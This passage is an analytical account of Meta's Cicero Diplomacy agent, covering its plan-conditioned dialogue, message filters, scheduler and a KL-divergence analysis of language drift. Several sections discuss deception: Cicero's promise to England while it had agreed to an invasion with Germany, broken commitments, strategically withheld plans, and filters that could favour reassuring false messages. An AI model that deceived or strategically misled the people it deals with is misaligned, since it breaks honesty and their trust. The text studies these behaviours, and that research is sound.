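The program therefore used two sources: the planner's prediction for the recipient and the imitation intent model, a network trained on the labelled human messages to predict which orders a person would express in the next message. It considered an action only if each source gave it at least a tenth of the probability of that source's top choice. Cicero then chose the remaining action that was best for itself, assuming that it carried out its own plan. If no action remained, it used the imitation intent model's top choice.

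The bargain between Austria and Italy illustrates this, with invented numbers. Cicero plays Austria and plans to attack Bohemia and support Italy's attack on Bulgaria.

| Italy's action | Planner's prediction | Imitation intent model | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Bulgaria, hold in Tyrolia | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Attack Bulgaria, support Austria into Bohemia | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
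| Hold in Greece, support Austria into Bohemia | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Holding in Greece would suit Austria best, but Italy gains nothing from it, and its probability of 0.02 is below the planner's cutoff of 0.05. Of the two remaining actions, Austria prefers the one with the support order, so Cicero puts that one in the intent. Cicero still predicts that Italy is most likely to hold in Tyrolia. It therefore requests a move that is better for Austria than the one it predicts, but not so much better that Italy would dismiss the request.

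The cutoffs are the main reason proposals stay reasonable. The planner's prediction mixes different types of player, so an action can pass either because the recipient is likely to play it anyway or because it would be good for them. The imitation intent model further limits proposals to actions that people discuss in similar conversations, which keeps the dialogue model close to its training examples. Within those limits, Cicero chooses by its own score alone, so the recipient's benefit affects the choice only through what the recipient would plausibly accept.

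Cicero also chose its own action before choosing the request. It did not search over pairs of actions for the best joint deal, although its prediction for the recipient already accounted for what both players might do.

The intent also included orders for the next few turns, which the imitation intent model generated by continuing from the orders already chosen for the current turn. Brown and colleagues explain that the future position was too uncertain to make careful planning worthwhile, and that skipping it saved time. As a result, reward influenced only the current turn's orders in an intent, and Cicero's messages about later turns described what a human player in its position would probably plan.

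### Learning what positions are worth without any conversation

All these choices rely on the value function. Human games were not enough to train it well, because the team had only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence about any one mid-game position. Cicero was weaker in simulations when it used a value function trained only on human games.

Self-play with full conversations, the obvious alternative, would have been far too slow because training needs a very large number of games. Seven copies of Cicero, each sending and receiving a total of 292 messages as it did in games with people, would exchange about 1,000 messages per game. Generating one message took 10 to 30 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, so a single game could take about three hours even at the fastest rate.

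Bakhtin and colleagues avoided the problem by noticing that the orders in human games already carry the marks of conversation. When Austria and Italy have made a deal, Austria's support order matches Italy's attack. A network that learns to predict the orders of all seven players together will reproduce such matches without reading a word. The team used a network of this kind as a joint anchor policy, which gives a probability $\tau(a)$ to each combination $a$ of everybody's orders. The planning formula became

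$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a) \exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is player $i$'s part of the combination. They call this version CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared".

Even this was too much to calculate exactly, because seven players with 35 actions each have over 60 billion combinations. The program instead drew samples and took one small step toward the improved policy at each point in training, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.03. In self-play, the agents planned each turn with the current networks. Training then adjusted the value function toward the expected value of the positions one turn later, and the policy toward the planned orders. The anchor policy never changed, so the agents could not gradually drift away from human conventions together.

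The resulting value function seems to have learned something about coordination, since it outperformed an earlier one only when the other agents coordinated. Brown and colleagues tested one agent against six imitation agents whose orders were coordinated. It scored 55% with the new value function and 47% with the earlier one, which came from a method that treated players as independent. In a mixed group of agents that did not coordinate, it scored 22% with the new value function and 26% with the earlier one.

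The value function can estimate how much players in a given position usually cooperate, but because it doesn't use the text of their messages, it can't account for, for example, England's fury about last year's betrayal.

### Honest at the moment of writing

Cicero's own half of the intent was always the action it currently planned to play. A planner could instead search for a false plan that would lead the recipient into a mistake, and pass it to the dialogue model to get a convincing lie.

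Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real action "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". Coordination matters in Diplomacy because support orders must match moves exactly. But using the real action could leak plans to the player Cicero was about to attack, and an openly hostile plan was sometimes unlike anything in the human messages.

Public descriptions of this honesty were broader. Mike Lewis, as quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab". Andrew Goff, answering on Reddit through the MetaAI_Official account, wrote that one could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

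How often a change of plan breaks a promise depends on how strongly promises constrain Cicero. The formula for Cicero's own action gives a rough estimate of this. Suppose that, after a promise, the anchor policy makes keeping it 20 times as likely as breaking it. The penalty for breaking it is $0.003 \times \log 20$, or about 0.009, so Cicero will break it for any gain above 0.9 percentage points of the total score, and the promise affects its choice only when the options are almost equally good. Cicero had no rule that it must tell the other player about the change, and its value function could not account for the loss of trust.

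Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Deception* that changes of plan cannot explain all of Cicero's misleading messages. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise to England after it had agreed to the invasion with Germany.

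The sequence of messages is weaker evidence about Cicero than it would be about a human player, because Cicero's planner chose orders for its units and never planned a sequence of messages. The plan could have changed between messages and then changed back. The dialogue model could also have written a message that didn't match its intent, as it did in about 7% of the unfiltered messages that Meta's experts rated. And according to Brown and colleagues, in the league games a separate machine handled the conversation with each player and did not restart its work when messages arrived from other players, so two machines could briefly have worked from different plans. Park and colleagues relied on transcripts of the game, but a record of Cicero's plans at each message would be needed to settle the question.

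The forum post *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that the plan may have changed each time but considers this a poor defense. It argues that an intention that can change every few seconds is hardly an intention, and that what matters is whether other players were misled. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also classes Cicero as deceptive because of what it led its targets to accept, regardless of what its builders intended.

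These criticisms seem right about what a human partner could rely on. Knowing that a promise was sincere when Cicero sent it doesn't help England. But the construction did remove one source of lies, the deliberate choice of a false plan, which may have had some effect. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) counted broken commitments whether or not the sender meant to deceive. They detected them in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% of people's messages.

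## Rejecting bad messages and deciding when to write

Even when given a sensible plan to express, the dialogue model made many mistakes. When experts rated its unfiltered messages, about one in eight contradicted the position on the board. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at that rate about 16 per game would have contained such an error. Bakhtin and colleagues also saw messages that contradicted Cicero's earlier conversations, described moves that had never happened or discussed impossible plans.

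One bad message could lead to others. The dialogue model reads the conversation so far, including Cicero's own messages, and tends to continue in the same style, so an incoherent message makes another one more likely. A human partner might also ask Cicero to explain the mistake. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that doing so is difficult and may produce more errors, or the partner may choose another ally.

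The team left the dialogue model as it was and checked its candidate messages before Cicero sent them. Most of the checks tested whether a message made sense. Others compared the message with Cicero's plan, estimated its effect on Cicero's score, or looked for particular words.

### Learning to recognize nonsense

Nonsense in Diplomacy messages is often impossible to spot without looking at the board. *AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from smaller Diplomacy dialogue models, including two written in good English. In one, Germany tells England that it will move a fleet to Helgoland Bight so that it can take Belgium, but that move doesn't help take Belgium. In the other, Russia tells Italy that it should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance, although Italy already has Marseilles.

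The obvious way to detect such messages is to train a classifier on many messages that people have labeled. Shi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Cicero, tried this with 5,885 messages from games in which dialogue models played each other. Experienced players marked 12% of them as nonsense. On 588 test messages, the classifier caught 51 of the 70 nonsensical ones but also flagged about 151 sensible ones.

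They also tried using the dialogue model to detect bad messages. If the model gives a high probability to "I don't understand your message" as a reply to a candidate, something is probably wrong with the candidate. (Cicero's team used the same idea to find likely lies in the training data.) An automatic search found 2,805 useful replies like this, and together they did about as well as the classifier. But checking the training and validation messages took about an hour on 200 graphics processors. On the eight processors that Cicero used to write a message, checking each candidate would take at least 17 seconds, which is too slow when a whole turn lasts five minutes.

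Cicero's builders had too few labels, so they created bad messages by corrupting real human ones to imitate the dialogue model's usual mistakes. They used the original messages as good examples.

| Corruption | How the team made it | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Replace a country or region with another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" becomes "Move to Picardy this turn" | Confusing places or players |
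| Missing context | Keep the message but delete one to three earlier messages from the conversation | Replies that don't follow from anything |
| Refilled blanks | Blank out half the words and let a model that sees neither the board nor the conversation fill them in | Plausible but wrong details |
| Weak writer | Let a model that sees only a short stretch of conversation, and no board, write the message | Messages unrelated to the position |
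| Weak reasons | Give the weak writer the start of a human message, up to a word such as "because", and let it finish | Bad explanations |
| Wrong numbers | Refill blanks with a model trained further on messages containing numbers from 2 to 18 | Miscounting units or territories by one or two |
| Wrong negations | Do the same with messages containing words such as "can't" or "won't" | Stating the opposite of the truth |

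Refilled blanks were particularly useful. Suppose a player wrote "I'll support your army into Munich if you leave Burgundy alone." The refilled version might be "I'll support your fleet into Holland if you leave Burgundy alone." The new sentence reads just as well, so a classifier can only tell the two apart by checking whether the recipient has a fleet near Holland.

The team trained 16 classifiers, each of which estimates the probability that a message is corrupt. Eight were trained on refilled blanks of the general kind, three on swapped names, and one on each of the other corruptions. Most received the position, recent orders and the intent as well as the conversation. For two of them, the input omitted who had written each message, and one of those two received only the conversation with the recipient. This variety was useful because a classifier with one set of inputs may catch an error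 that a classifier with another set misses.

The program rejected a message if any classifier's probability was above that classifier's threshold:

$$\text{reject } y \quad \text{if} \quad p_i(y) > t_i \ \text{ for at least one } i \in \{1, \dots, 16\}.$$

Under a majority vote, the classifier for wrong numbers would nearly always be outvoted, since few of the others learned much about counting. Letting any one classifier reject a message avoids this, but false alarms add up. In live games, individual classifiers rejected between 0.8% and 19.7% of messages. Together they rejected 53%, rather than the roughly 86% expected if their rejections had been independent, because they often rejected the same messages.

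The thresholds therefore had to be set together. Even with five settings per classifier, there are over 150 billion combinations, so the team tried combinations at random and compared how much nonsense each one caught with how many messages it rejected.

### How much nonsense they caught

Experts still had to label some messages to set the thresholds and measure the results, though far fewer than training would have required. The published figures come from several sets of messages and are easy to mix up.

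| Set | Messages | Labelled nonsense | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set, from 11 games against people during development | 1,448 | 348 | 90.2% of nonsense caught, 63.19% of all messages rejected |
| Evaluation set, from the same 11 games | 362 | 96 | 83% of nonsense caught |
| Test set, from 10 games in the online league before the final Cicero joined | 1,457 | 214 | Used to compare settings and measure message length |
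| Live league games | No labels | Unknown | 52.78% of candidates rejected |

On the tuning set, the classifiers caught about 314 of the 348 nonsensical messages but also rejected about 601 of the 1,100 sound ones, so nearly two thirds of the rejected messages were sound. Among the messages that passed, the share of nonsense fell from 24% to about 6%. The dialogue model had to write an average of 2.72 messages for each one that passed.

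These figures probably somewhat overstate the filter's performance because the team chose the thresholds using the same messages. The 83% from the evaluation set, or about 80 messages out of 96, better indicates how the filter would do on new messages. The test set is not fully independent, since Bakhtin and colleagues considered its results when they selected the final thresholds. The rate in live games measures only how often the filter intervened. Nobody labelled those messages, so how much nonsense the filter caught there is unknown.

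Rejecting some sound messages is acceptable if the replacements are just as good, but the replacements may be bland. A message such as "ok" is hardly ever wrong, while a detailed proposal for three units can be wrong in many ways. A strict filter could therefore reject every interesting message and make Cicero a dull partner that never proposed anything.

To check for this, the team measured the median length of the messages that passed and how many contained numbers or game terms such as "fleet" and "London". With the final settings, the median length on the test set fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

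This depended largely on how the team corrupted the training messages. For comparison, they tried a simple filter that rejected any message containing a word to which the dialogue model assigned too low a probability. When this filter was set to catch most nonsense, the messages that passed were shorter and less specific. Classifiers trained on the weak writer's messages also tended to favor short messages, but most of those trained on messages with refilled blanks did not. This is probably because a refilled message has about the same length and structure as the original, so the classifier can't learn to treat length as a sign of nonsense.

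Length and vocabulary are crude measures of whether a message is interesting, since a long message about London can still be dull. The team did not report asking experts whether filtering made the messages less interesting overall.

### Messages that contradict the plan

A message can make perfect sense on the board and still misstate what Cicero is about to do. The team looked for these cases with a network that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. If Cicero plans the action $a$ and is considering the message $y$ in the context $x$, the program calculates

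$$\Delta = P(a \mid x, y) - P(a \mid x)$$

and rejects the message if $\Delta$ is below $-0.005$.

Suppose Austria plans to attack Bohemia from Vienna, and the network gives this plan a probability of 0.30. If adding "I'm keeping my army in Vienna this turn" to the conversation lowers the probability to 0.10, the program rejects the message. A question about Turkey might leave the probability at 0.30, and a request for help in Bohemia would raise it.

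The team set the threshold using 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero had written in five games against people. Experts found 20 that did not match the intent. The filter caught 65% of these but also rejected 24% of the messages that did match.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the intent | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Does not | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

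Only about one rejected message in 19 was a real contradiction, mostly because 98% of messages were sound, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more of them than there were contradictions to catch. The filter reduced the share of contradictions from 2.0% to 0.9%. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the 24% in the main paper as a share of all messages, which would mean 230 sound messages lost instead of 238. Because it rests on only 20 contradictions, the 65% detection rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the team measured it on the same messages it used to set the threshold.

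Many of the false alarms did no harm. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed the filter's rejections in five self-play games found that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but that they were either bad or "generic waffle". The expert thought the dialogue was better with the filter and found no case where a blocked contradiction would have helped Cicero. In live games, the filter rejected 18.78% of the dialogue model's messages.

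The formula covers only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a message can misstate what Cicero wants from the recipient, or what it plans for next year, without affecting $\Delta$ much. The threshold is also an absolute difference, so an action that starts with a probability below 0.005 can never trigger a rejection, because its probability cannot fall by that much. These are the actions a human player would least expect from Cicero, including some surprise attacks. MetaAI_Official's statement that the filter removed "the most egregious cases" seems about right.

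### Messages that give too much away

Truthful messages could also hurt Cicero. Because the intent contained Cicero's real plan, the dialogue model sometimes generated messages that revealed to an enemy where the attack was coming. Bakhtin and colleagues call these information leaks and compare them to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock.

To find them, the program sampled eight candidate messages and estimated how the recipient would respond to each. It added the candidate to the conversation, recalculated the anchor policy and ran piKL, the planning algorithm, to predict the recipient's orders. It then calculated Cicero's expected score if it played its planned action $a_i^*$ against that prediction. Leaving out the other five players, the value of a message $m$ to player $j$ is

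$$V(m) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid x, m)\, u_i(a_i^*, a_j).$$

Suppose that Cicero plays Austria and plans to attack Venice. It expects a score of 0.20 if Italy leaves Venice undefended and 0.15 if Italy defends it. One candidate message mentions the attack, which gives a 0.8 probability that Italy defends and an expected score of 0.160. Another asks about Turkey, which gives a probability of only 0.3 and an expected score of 0.185. Mentioning the attack therefore lowers Cicero's expected share of the total score by 2.5 percentage points.

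The prediction assumes that the recipient knows what the message reveals but not Cicero's chosen action. Messages can affect the result only by changing what the recipient is likely to do. A ridiculous request, such as asking Italy to give away Venice for nothing, gains little value because piKL predicts that Italy will probably refuse.

In most situations, all eight candidates had nearly the same value and the differences were mostly noise. The filter intervened only if the best value exceeded the worst by at least 0.007 or was at least 1.1 times as large. The ratio matters only when the worst value is below 0.07, about half an even share, because a 10% gap is then smaller than 0.007. The team chose these limits so that the filter would act in about 15% of cases. When it acted, the program discarded the three lowest-valued candidates and picked one of the other five at random.

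Cicero calculates eight scores but does not simply send the best message, because Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. The scores are also only estimates, and the highest of the eight is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. A program that always sent the top message would therefore tend to choose messages whose value it had overestimated. For instance, a false thank-you like Russia's to England might score very well but merely annoy a person. In the game of books, hats and balls, agents that always sent the top-scoring message had done fairly well against people, but that game was much simpler to predict.

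Experts compared rejected and accepted messages in 127 situations where the filter would have acted. When they preferred one of the two, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but the filter still rejected the message they preferred in the other 38%. This is another reason to think that a program using the scores to pick a single message would often have picked badly.

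This filter let game reward directly influence wording. If two candidate messages expressed the same plan, Cicero was less likely to send the one that revealed more of it to an enemy. MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero might strategically withhold details from a player it was going to attack. The value calculation included no preference for truth, so a reassuring but false message could score well. The check against the intent was meant to block such messages, but it missed about a third of contradictions in the team's test.

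### Word lists and short messages

The remaining filters were simple rules. The table shows how many messages they rejected in a sample of 1,330 raw messages from Cicero's first 15 live games. A few messages broke more than one rule, so the numbers add up to slightly more than 1,330.

| Rule | Messages rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 133 | 10.0% |
| Exact repeats | 51 | 3.8% |
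| Formatting and other problems | 14 | 1.1% |
| Topics Cicero knew nothing about | 10 | 0.8% |
| Offensive or rude language | 4 | 0.3% |
| None of these | 1,124 | 84.5% |

The rule about short messages was meant to break a feedback loop. If Cicero writes "Sounds good!" and then "Ok!", the dialogue model's input contains two short messages from Cicero, and the model is likely to generate a third. The program therefore rejected a message of fewer than 20 characters if it was Cicero's first to that recipient in the turn or if Cicero's previous message to them in the turn was also that short.

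The rule also helped preserve the style set by the expert-written opening messages. A separate rule blocked exact repeats of messages Cicero had already sent in the same turn, though it would not have stopped a slight rephrasing.

Human players often chat about their lives, earlier games or problems with the website, and the dialogue model learned to do the same. It had no information about these topics, so it made up what it wrote about them. The team read messages from self-play games and compiled about 100 words and phrases to block, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". Other rules blocked web and e-mail addresses, common names and imitations of the website's automatic notices.

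The team used a special list to filter offensive language because ordinary toxicity classifiers don't suit a game about war, where "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are normal messages. They started with a public list of offensive words, added insults from the human games, and then prompted the dialogue model with an aggressive message followed by "He's such a..." to see which insults it would produce. In ordinary games Cicero rarely wrote anything offensive even before filtering, but the team found that hostile messages could easily lead it to do so.

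Bakhtin and colleagues also noticed that Cicero used "he" and "him" too often for other players. In the human messages, 75% of the third-person pronouns they counted were masculine and 1% were feminine. They leave this problem to future work and describe no filter for it.

The rules rejected about 15% of raw messages, the check against the intent 19% and the nonsense classifiers 53%. If these rejections were independent, about a third of messages would have passed all three filters. The true share depends on how much the rejections overlapped, which the team did not report.

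### A contradiction that got through

In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of its builders played Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy replied that this was already the plan. Later, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy protested that Cicero had suggested the move, but agreed to hold and offered support for a move to the Aegean Sea. Cicero cheerfully accepted without explaining the change.

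Meta published this exchange in its announcement as an example of how Cicero could undermine its own goals, and said the filters were "not perfect". Bakhtin and colleagues do not say why the message passed, but Cicero's design suggests some reasons. Cicero planned again after every message and could change its proposal for Italy each time, and no rule required a new request to agree with an old one. The check against the intent measured only the probability of Austria's own orders, which a new proposal for Italy's armies might hardly affect. The value filter covered only the recipient's likely moves this turn, so it did not account for Italy's irritation.

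The nonsense classifiers were the only remaining filters that might have caught the second message. They received the earlier conversation as input, and some of their training examples would have contradicted it by accident, but none of the corruptions was designed to reverse a player's own earlier request. The second message also made sense for the position, and people do sometimes change their minds in this way. A human player would probably have added "sorry, I've been thinking", but Cicero's filters didn't check whether such an apology was missing.

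### Deciding whether to write

Besides filtering its messages, Cicero had to decide whether to write at all. A player who seldom writes gets few allies. But if a player writes too much, the conversation becomes unlike the training examples, and the dialogue model is more likely to produce nonsense. Unusual timing might also reveal that the player is a machine. Some messages, such as an angry complaint or a bad proposal, are best left unanswered.

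The team trained a network called the message scheduler to predict how long a human player would wait before writing to each other player. If Austria writes to Italy 40 seconds after it last sent or received a message, the correct answer for Italy is 40 seconds. For the other five players, the records show only that Austria would have waited at least 40 seconds, so training rewards the network for giving high probability to waits of 40 seconds or more. If a player sends and receives no more messages before the turn ends, the correct answer for every recipient is an infinite wait.

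The network did not time messages very well. WebDiplomacy had not recorded when turns began and ended, so the network could not learn how people behave as a deadline approaches. It often scheduled messages too late for an answer, or even after the turn was over. The team therefore used it only to decide whether to write. Cicero wrote to a player if the predicted probability of an infinite wait was below 0.75. It sent the message after 15 seconds, or after planning and generating it if that took longer.

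The threshold of 0.75 favors talking, since Cicero would write even when the network gave silence almost three times the probability of a message. The team chose it using 59 situations in which people had judged whether a message deserved a reply, and with this threshold the scheduler matched their judgments in 92% of them, about 54. Because the set was small and was used both to choose the threshold and to measure the result, the true accuracy could easily be several points lower.

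Imitating the average human would have made Cicero too quiet. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The scheduler also could not see Cicero's plans, so it might leave Cicero silent when an attack depended on somebody's support. The team added two rules to correct this:

- In the first two years of the game, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn.
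- In any turn, it tried to write to a player if its first plan had the two of them supporting or convoying each other's units, or attacking the same opponent.

After the first two years, the rule about cooperation applied to at least one player in 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of Cicero's messages. So most of Cicero's later messages came from the scheduler or were replies to people.

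These rules led Cicero to write often. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organized, it sent 6,960 messages to human players, about 35% more than the 5,151 it received from them. Turns in those games lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league, so Cicero had more time to write.

Speed was a problem in the league's five-minute turns. Cicero normally restarted the message it was writing whenever a new one arrived, because the new message might change its plan. But with six people writing to it, messages could arrive faster than it could finish one, and it might never have sent anything. The team therefore let only messages from the recipient interrupt it, and accepted that what it sent might be slightly out of date with what other players had written. Cicero also reused its plan for several messages in a row if nobody had written to it since making the plan.

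The team originally aimed for games with 24-hour turns but switched to shorter turns because a single game could take months. In a MetaAI_Official answer signed with Emily Dinan's initials, the team explained that messages in the slow games are longer and that people would have more time to question Cicero about its mistakes. Andrew Goff added that the timing rules would have to change too, because a player who always answers within five minutes, day and night, "would not feel right at all".

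## Measuring how far the messages could move from human ones

The dialogue model did not change during play, but the messages Cicero sent were not a representative sample of what the model would write, because the planner chose the plans they were based on and the filters discarded more than half of the candidates. Selection alone can distort language badly. If a program sampled a billion messages and sent only the highest-scoring one, that message might look nothing like what a person would write.

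How far the messages could move from human ones depends on how strongly Cicero selected among them. Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure this, but they published enough numbers to calculate some limits. The calculations below use those numbers and do not come from Meta's papers.

KL divergence is a suitable measure if it compares the messages Cicero sent with those the dialogue model would have written for the same plan in the same context. The earlier example of the instructor program, which should send "push red" for one shape and "push blue" for the other, shows why the plan must be kept fixed. If the program swaps the two messages and the shapes are equally common, it still sends each message half the time, so the overall mix of messages doesn't change. But if the program was right 99% of the time for a given shape and is now wrong 99% of the time, the KL divergence for that shape is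 4.5 nats.

### Filtering

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of message $y$ under the dialogue model, and let $a$ be the share of candidates that pass the filter. A program that keeps sampling until a candidate passes will send each acceptable message with probability $q(y) = p(y)/a$, and will never send the others. The KL divergence is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \ln \frac{1}{a}.$$

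Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove the same formula in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024). They also point out that no other distribution that always satisfies the filter is closer to the original model.

In live games, the nonsense classifiers passed 47.22% of candidates, which gives a distance of 0.75 nats. On the messages used for tuning, they passed 36.81%, which gives 1.00 nats. Both distances are small compared with the dialogue model's average loss on human messages, which was about 2.04 nats per word piece. At the live rate, filtering can make a message at most 2.1 times as likely, so a garbled sentence that the model would write once in a million attempts would still appear at most about twice in a million.

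The rate varies between situations, and where the classifiers reject nine candidates out of ten, the distance is 2.3 nats. The other filters add to this distance. If the published rates all refer to raw candidates and no candidate failed more than one kind of filter, 12.9% of candidates would have passed every filter, and the distance would be 2.04 nats. If the rejections were instead independent, the distance would be 1.13 nats.

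The value filter, which picked at random among the best five of eight candidates, moved the messages even less. It raised a candidate's chance of selection from 1/8 to at most 1/5, so no message became more than 8/5 times as likely. This adds at most $\ln(8/5)$, or 0.47 nats. The exact figure is about 0.25 nats if no two candidates have the same value. Because the team set the filter to act in only about 15% of cases, it added at most about 0.07 nats on average.

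Always sending the best of the eight would have been much stronger selection. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that choosing the best of $n$ samples moves a model by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.20 nats for eight.

Nucleus sampling, an ordinary setting for drawing words, could have had a larger effect than either filter. It keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step, so by the same formula it moves the model by up to $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats, per word piece. Over a message of 20 pieces, that could add up to 2.1 nats. This shift favors common wording over rare wording, regardless of reward.

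Filtering also moved the messages partly toward human language. In the tuning set, 24% of messages were nonsense. A perfect filter would have removed only those, which would have moved the messages by 0.27 nats and presumably made them more human-like. Most of the remaining distance came from rejecting sound messages.

### Choosing plans

Filtering starts from a given plan, but Cicero's plans also differed from those a person would have had. Let $h(z \mid x)$ be the imitation intent model's probability that a human message in context $x$ would express plan $z$. Bakhtin and colleagues note that you can imitate human messages by drawing a plan from this model and giving it to the dialogue model:

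$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, h(z \mid x).$$

Cicero replaced $h$ with its own choice of plan and left the other factor unchanged. Passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them, a result called the data-processing inequality. The dialogue model is such a process, so choosing plans differently from people cannot move the messages further than it moves the plans.

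A different plan may change the messages much less. When Meta's team gave the model two different plans for England, it wrote the same question to Russia, word for word.

Cicero used a single plan $z^*$ for each message. The KL divergence of that choice from human plans is $\ln(1/h(z^*))$, where $h(z^*)$ is the probability that a person's message would express that plan. This limits how far the messages could move from human ones. The limit is 2.3 nats for a plan that people would express in 10% of messages and 6.9 nats for one they would express in 0.1%.

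The one-tenth cutoff for requests keeps the recipient's half of the plan fairly ordinary. If the imitation intent model's top choice has probability $m$, the chosen action has probability at least $m/10$, and the distance is at most $\ln(10/m)$. In the invented example where Austria asks Italy for support into Bohemia, $m$ is 0.60, so the limit is 2.8 nats. Cicero chose the model's top request, so the actual distance was only 0.5 nats.

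This limit applies only to the recipient's action. Bakhtin and colleagues do not say whether the model's input included Cicero's own planned action when it evaluated the request. If it didn't, a request that was common by itself could still be very unusual in combination with Cicero's orders.

Cicero's own action had no comparable limit. For every 0.003 of the total score gained, the planner would accept an action about 2.7 times less probable under the anchor policy, so for a gain of 0.03 it would accept one about 22,000 times less probable. The anchor policy also predicts what people do, which can differ greatly from what they tell others they will do.

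### Attacks that people do not announce

This difference is clearest in attacks. Bakhtin and colleagues report that when Cicero intended a hostile action, its plans sometimes fell outside the range of the training data, because people may rarely reveal their hostile intentions.

Suppose Austria is about to attack Italy. The attack may be a normal move, with a probability of 0.2 under the anchor policy, but few human players reveal such a plan in their messages to Italy. They stay silent, talk about something else or promise peace. The labelling probably made examples of messages paired with an attack even rarer, because a convincing promise of peace received a peaceful label whatever its writer did next. The remaining examples were presumably mostly threats and messages between players already at war.

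If only one human message in 10,000 in such a context expresses an attack on its recipient, the limit on how far Cicero's message can move is 9.2 nats, which is too loose to be very useful. The inequality also assumes that the dialogue model writes what a person with the given plan would write. Training ensures this only on average, and a plan that appears in one message out of 10,000 accounts for a ten-thousandth of the training loss, so the model could write very strange messages for that plan with almost no effect on its perplexity. During a game, however, the planner would choose that plan whenever the attack was valuable enough.

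Bakhtin and colleagues relied on the message filters to reduce this risk. But the nonsense classifiers were trained on the same human messages, so their training data probably also included few hostile plans.

The design therefore protects fairly well against drift when Cicero is cooperating, but much less well when it is about to attack. This drift also differs from that in the early experiments, where reward changed what the words meant. Cicero's words keep the meaning they had after imitation, but the model has to express something that people almost never express.

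### Putting a price on drift instead

The usual alternative is to train the language model on reward and penalize it for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of itself from before the training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the objective, which for a single context $x$ is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

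Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. They list language drift among the problems the penalty is meant to reduce. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each message by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the formula piKL uses for moves, applied to text.

The penalty sets a price, and $\beta$ determines how high it is. Suppose that Meta had trained the dialogue model with a reward of 1 for every message that passed the nonsense classifiers and 0 for every other message. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives formulas for the ideal result with this kind of reward. Starting from the live pass rate, they give:

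| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Messages that pass | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47% | 0 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.71 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 100% | Approaching 0.75 |

As the penalty weight approaches zero, ideal training approaches the same distribution that Cicero obtained by filtering. Actual training may not reach that distribution. Dymetman argues that a real network often can't represent it, and that when the penalty is weak, training pushes the network toward a few outputs that are sure to pass the filter.

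Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is acceptable if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. In the model being trained, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. Filtering the original model's output would have kept all nine acceptable sequences in their original proportions. About 35% of that output was acceptable, so the filtered distribution would have been 1.05 nats from the original.

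In Diplomacy, the equivalent would be a model that answers everything with "ok". Cicero's filters could favor bland messages, but their rejection rates limited how much. The filters also could not train the dialogue model to write more bland messages.

The penalty is also easy to implement incorrectly. Programs have to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues compared four common ways of including this estimate in training, and only one gave the correct gradient on average. Another gave a gradient that averaged zero, so the penalty had no systematic effect however large $\beta$ was.

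Many developers no longer use the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course, Lambert says that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the published training methods for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert's team trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Lambert adds that a model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from its own outputs.

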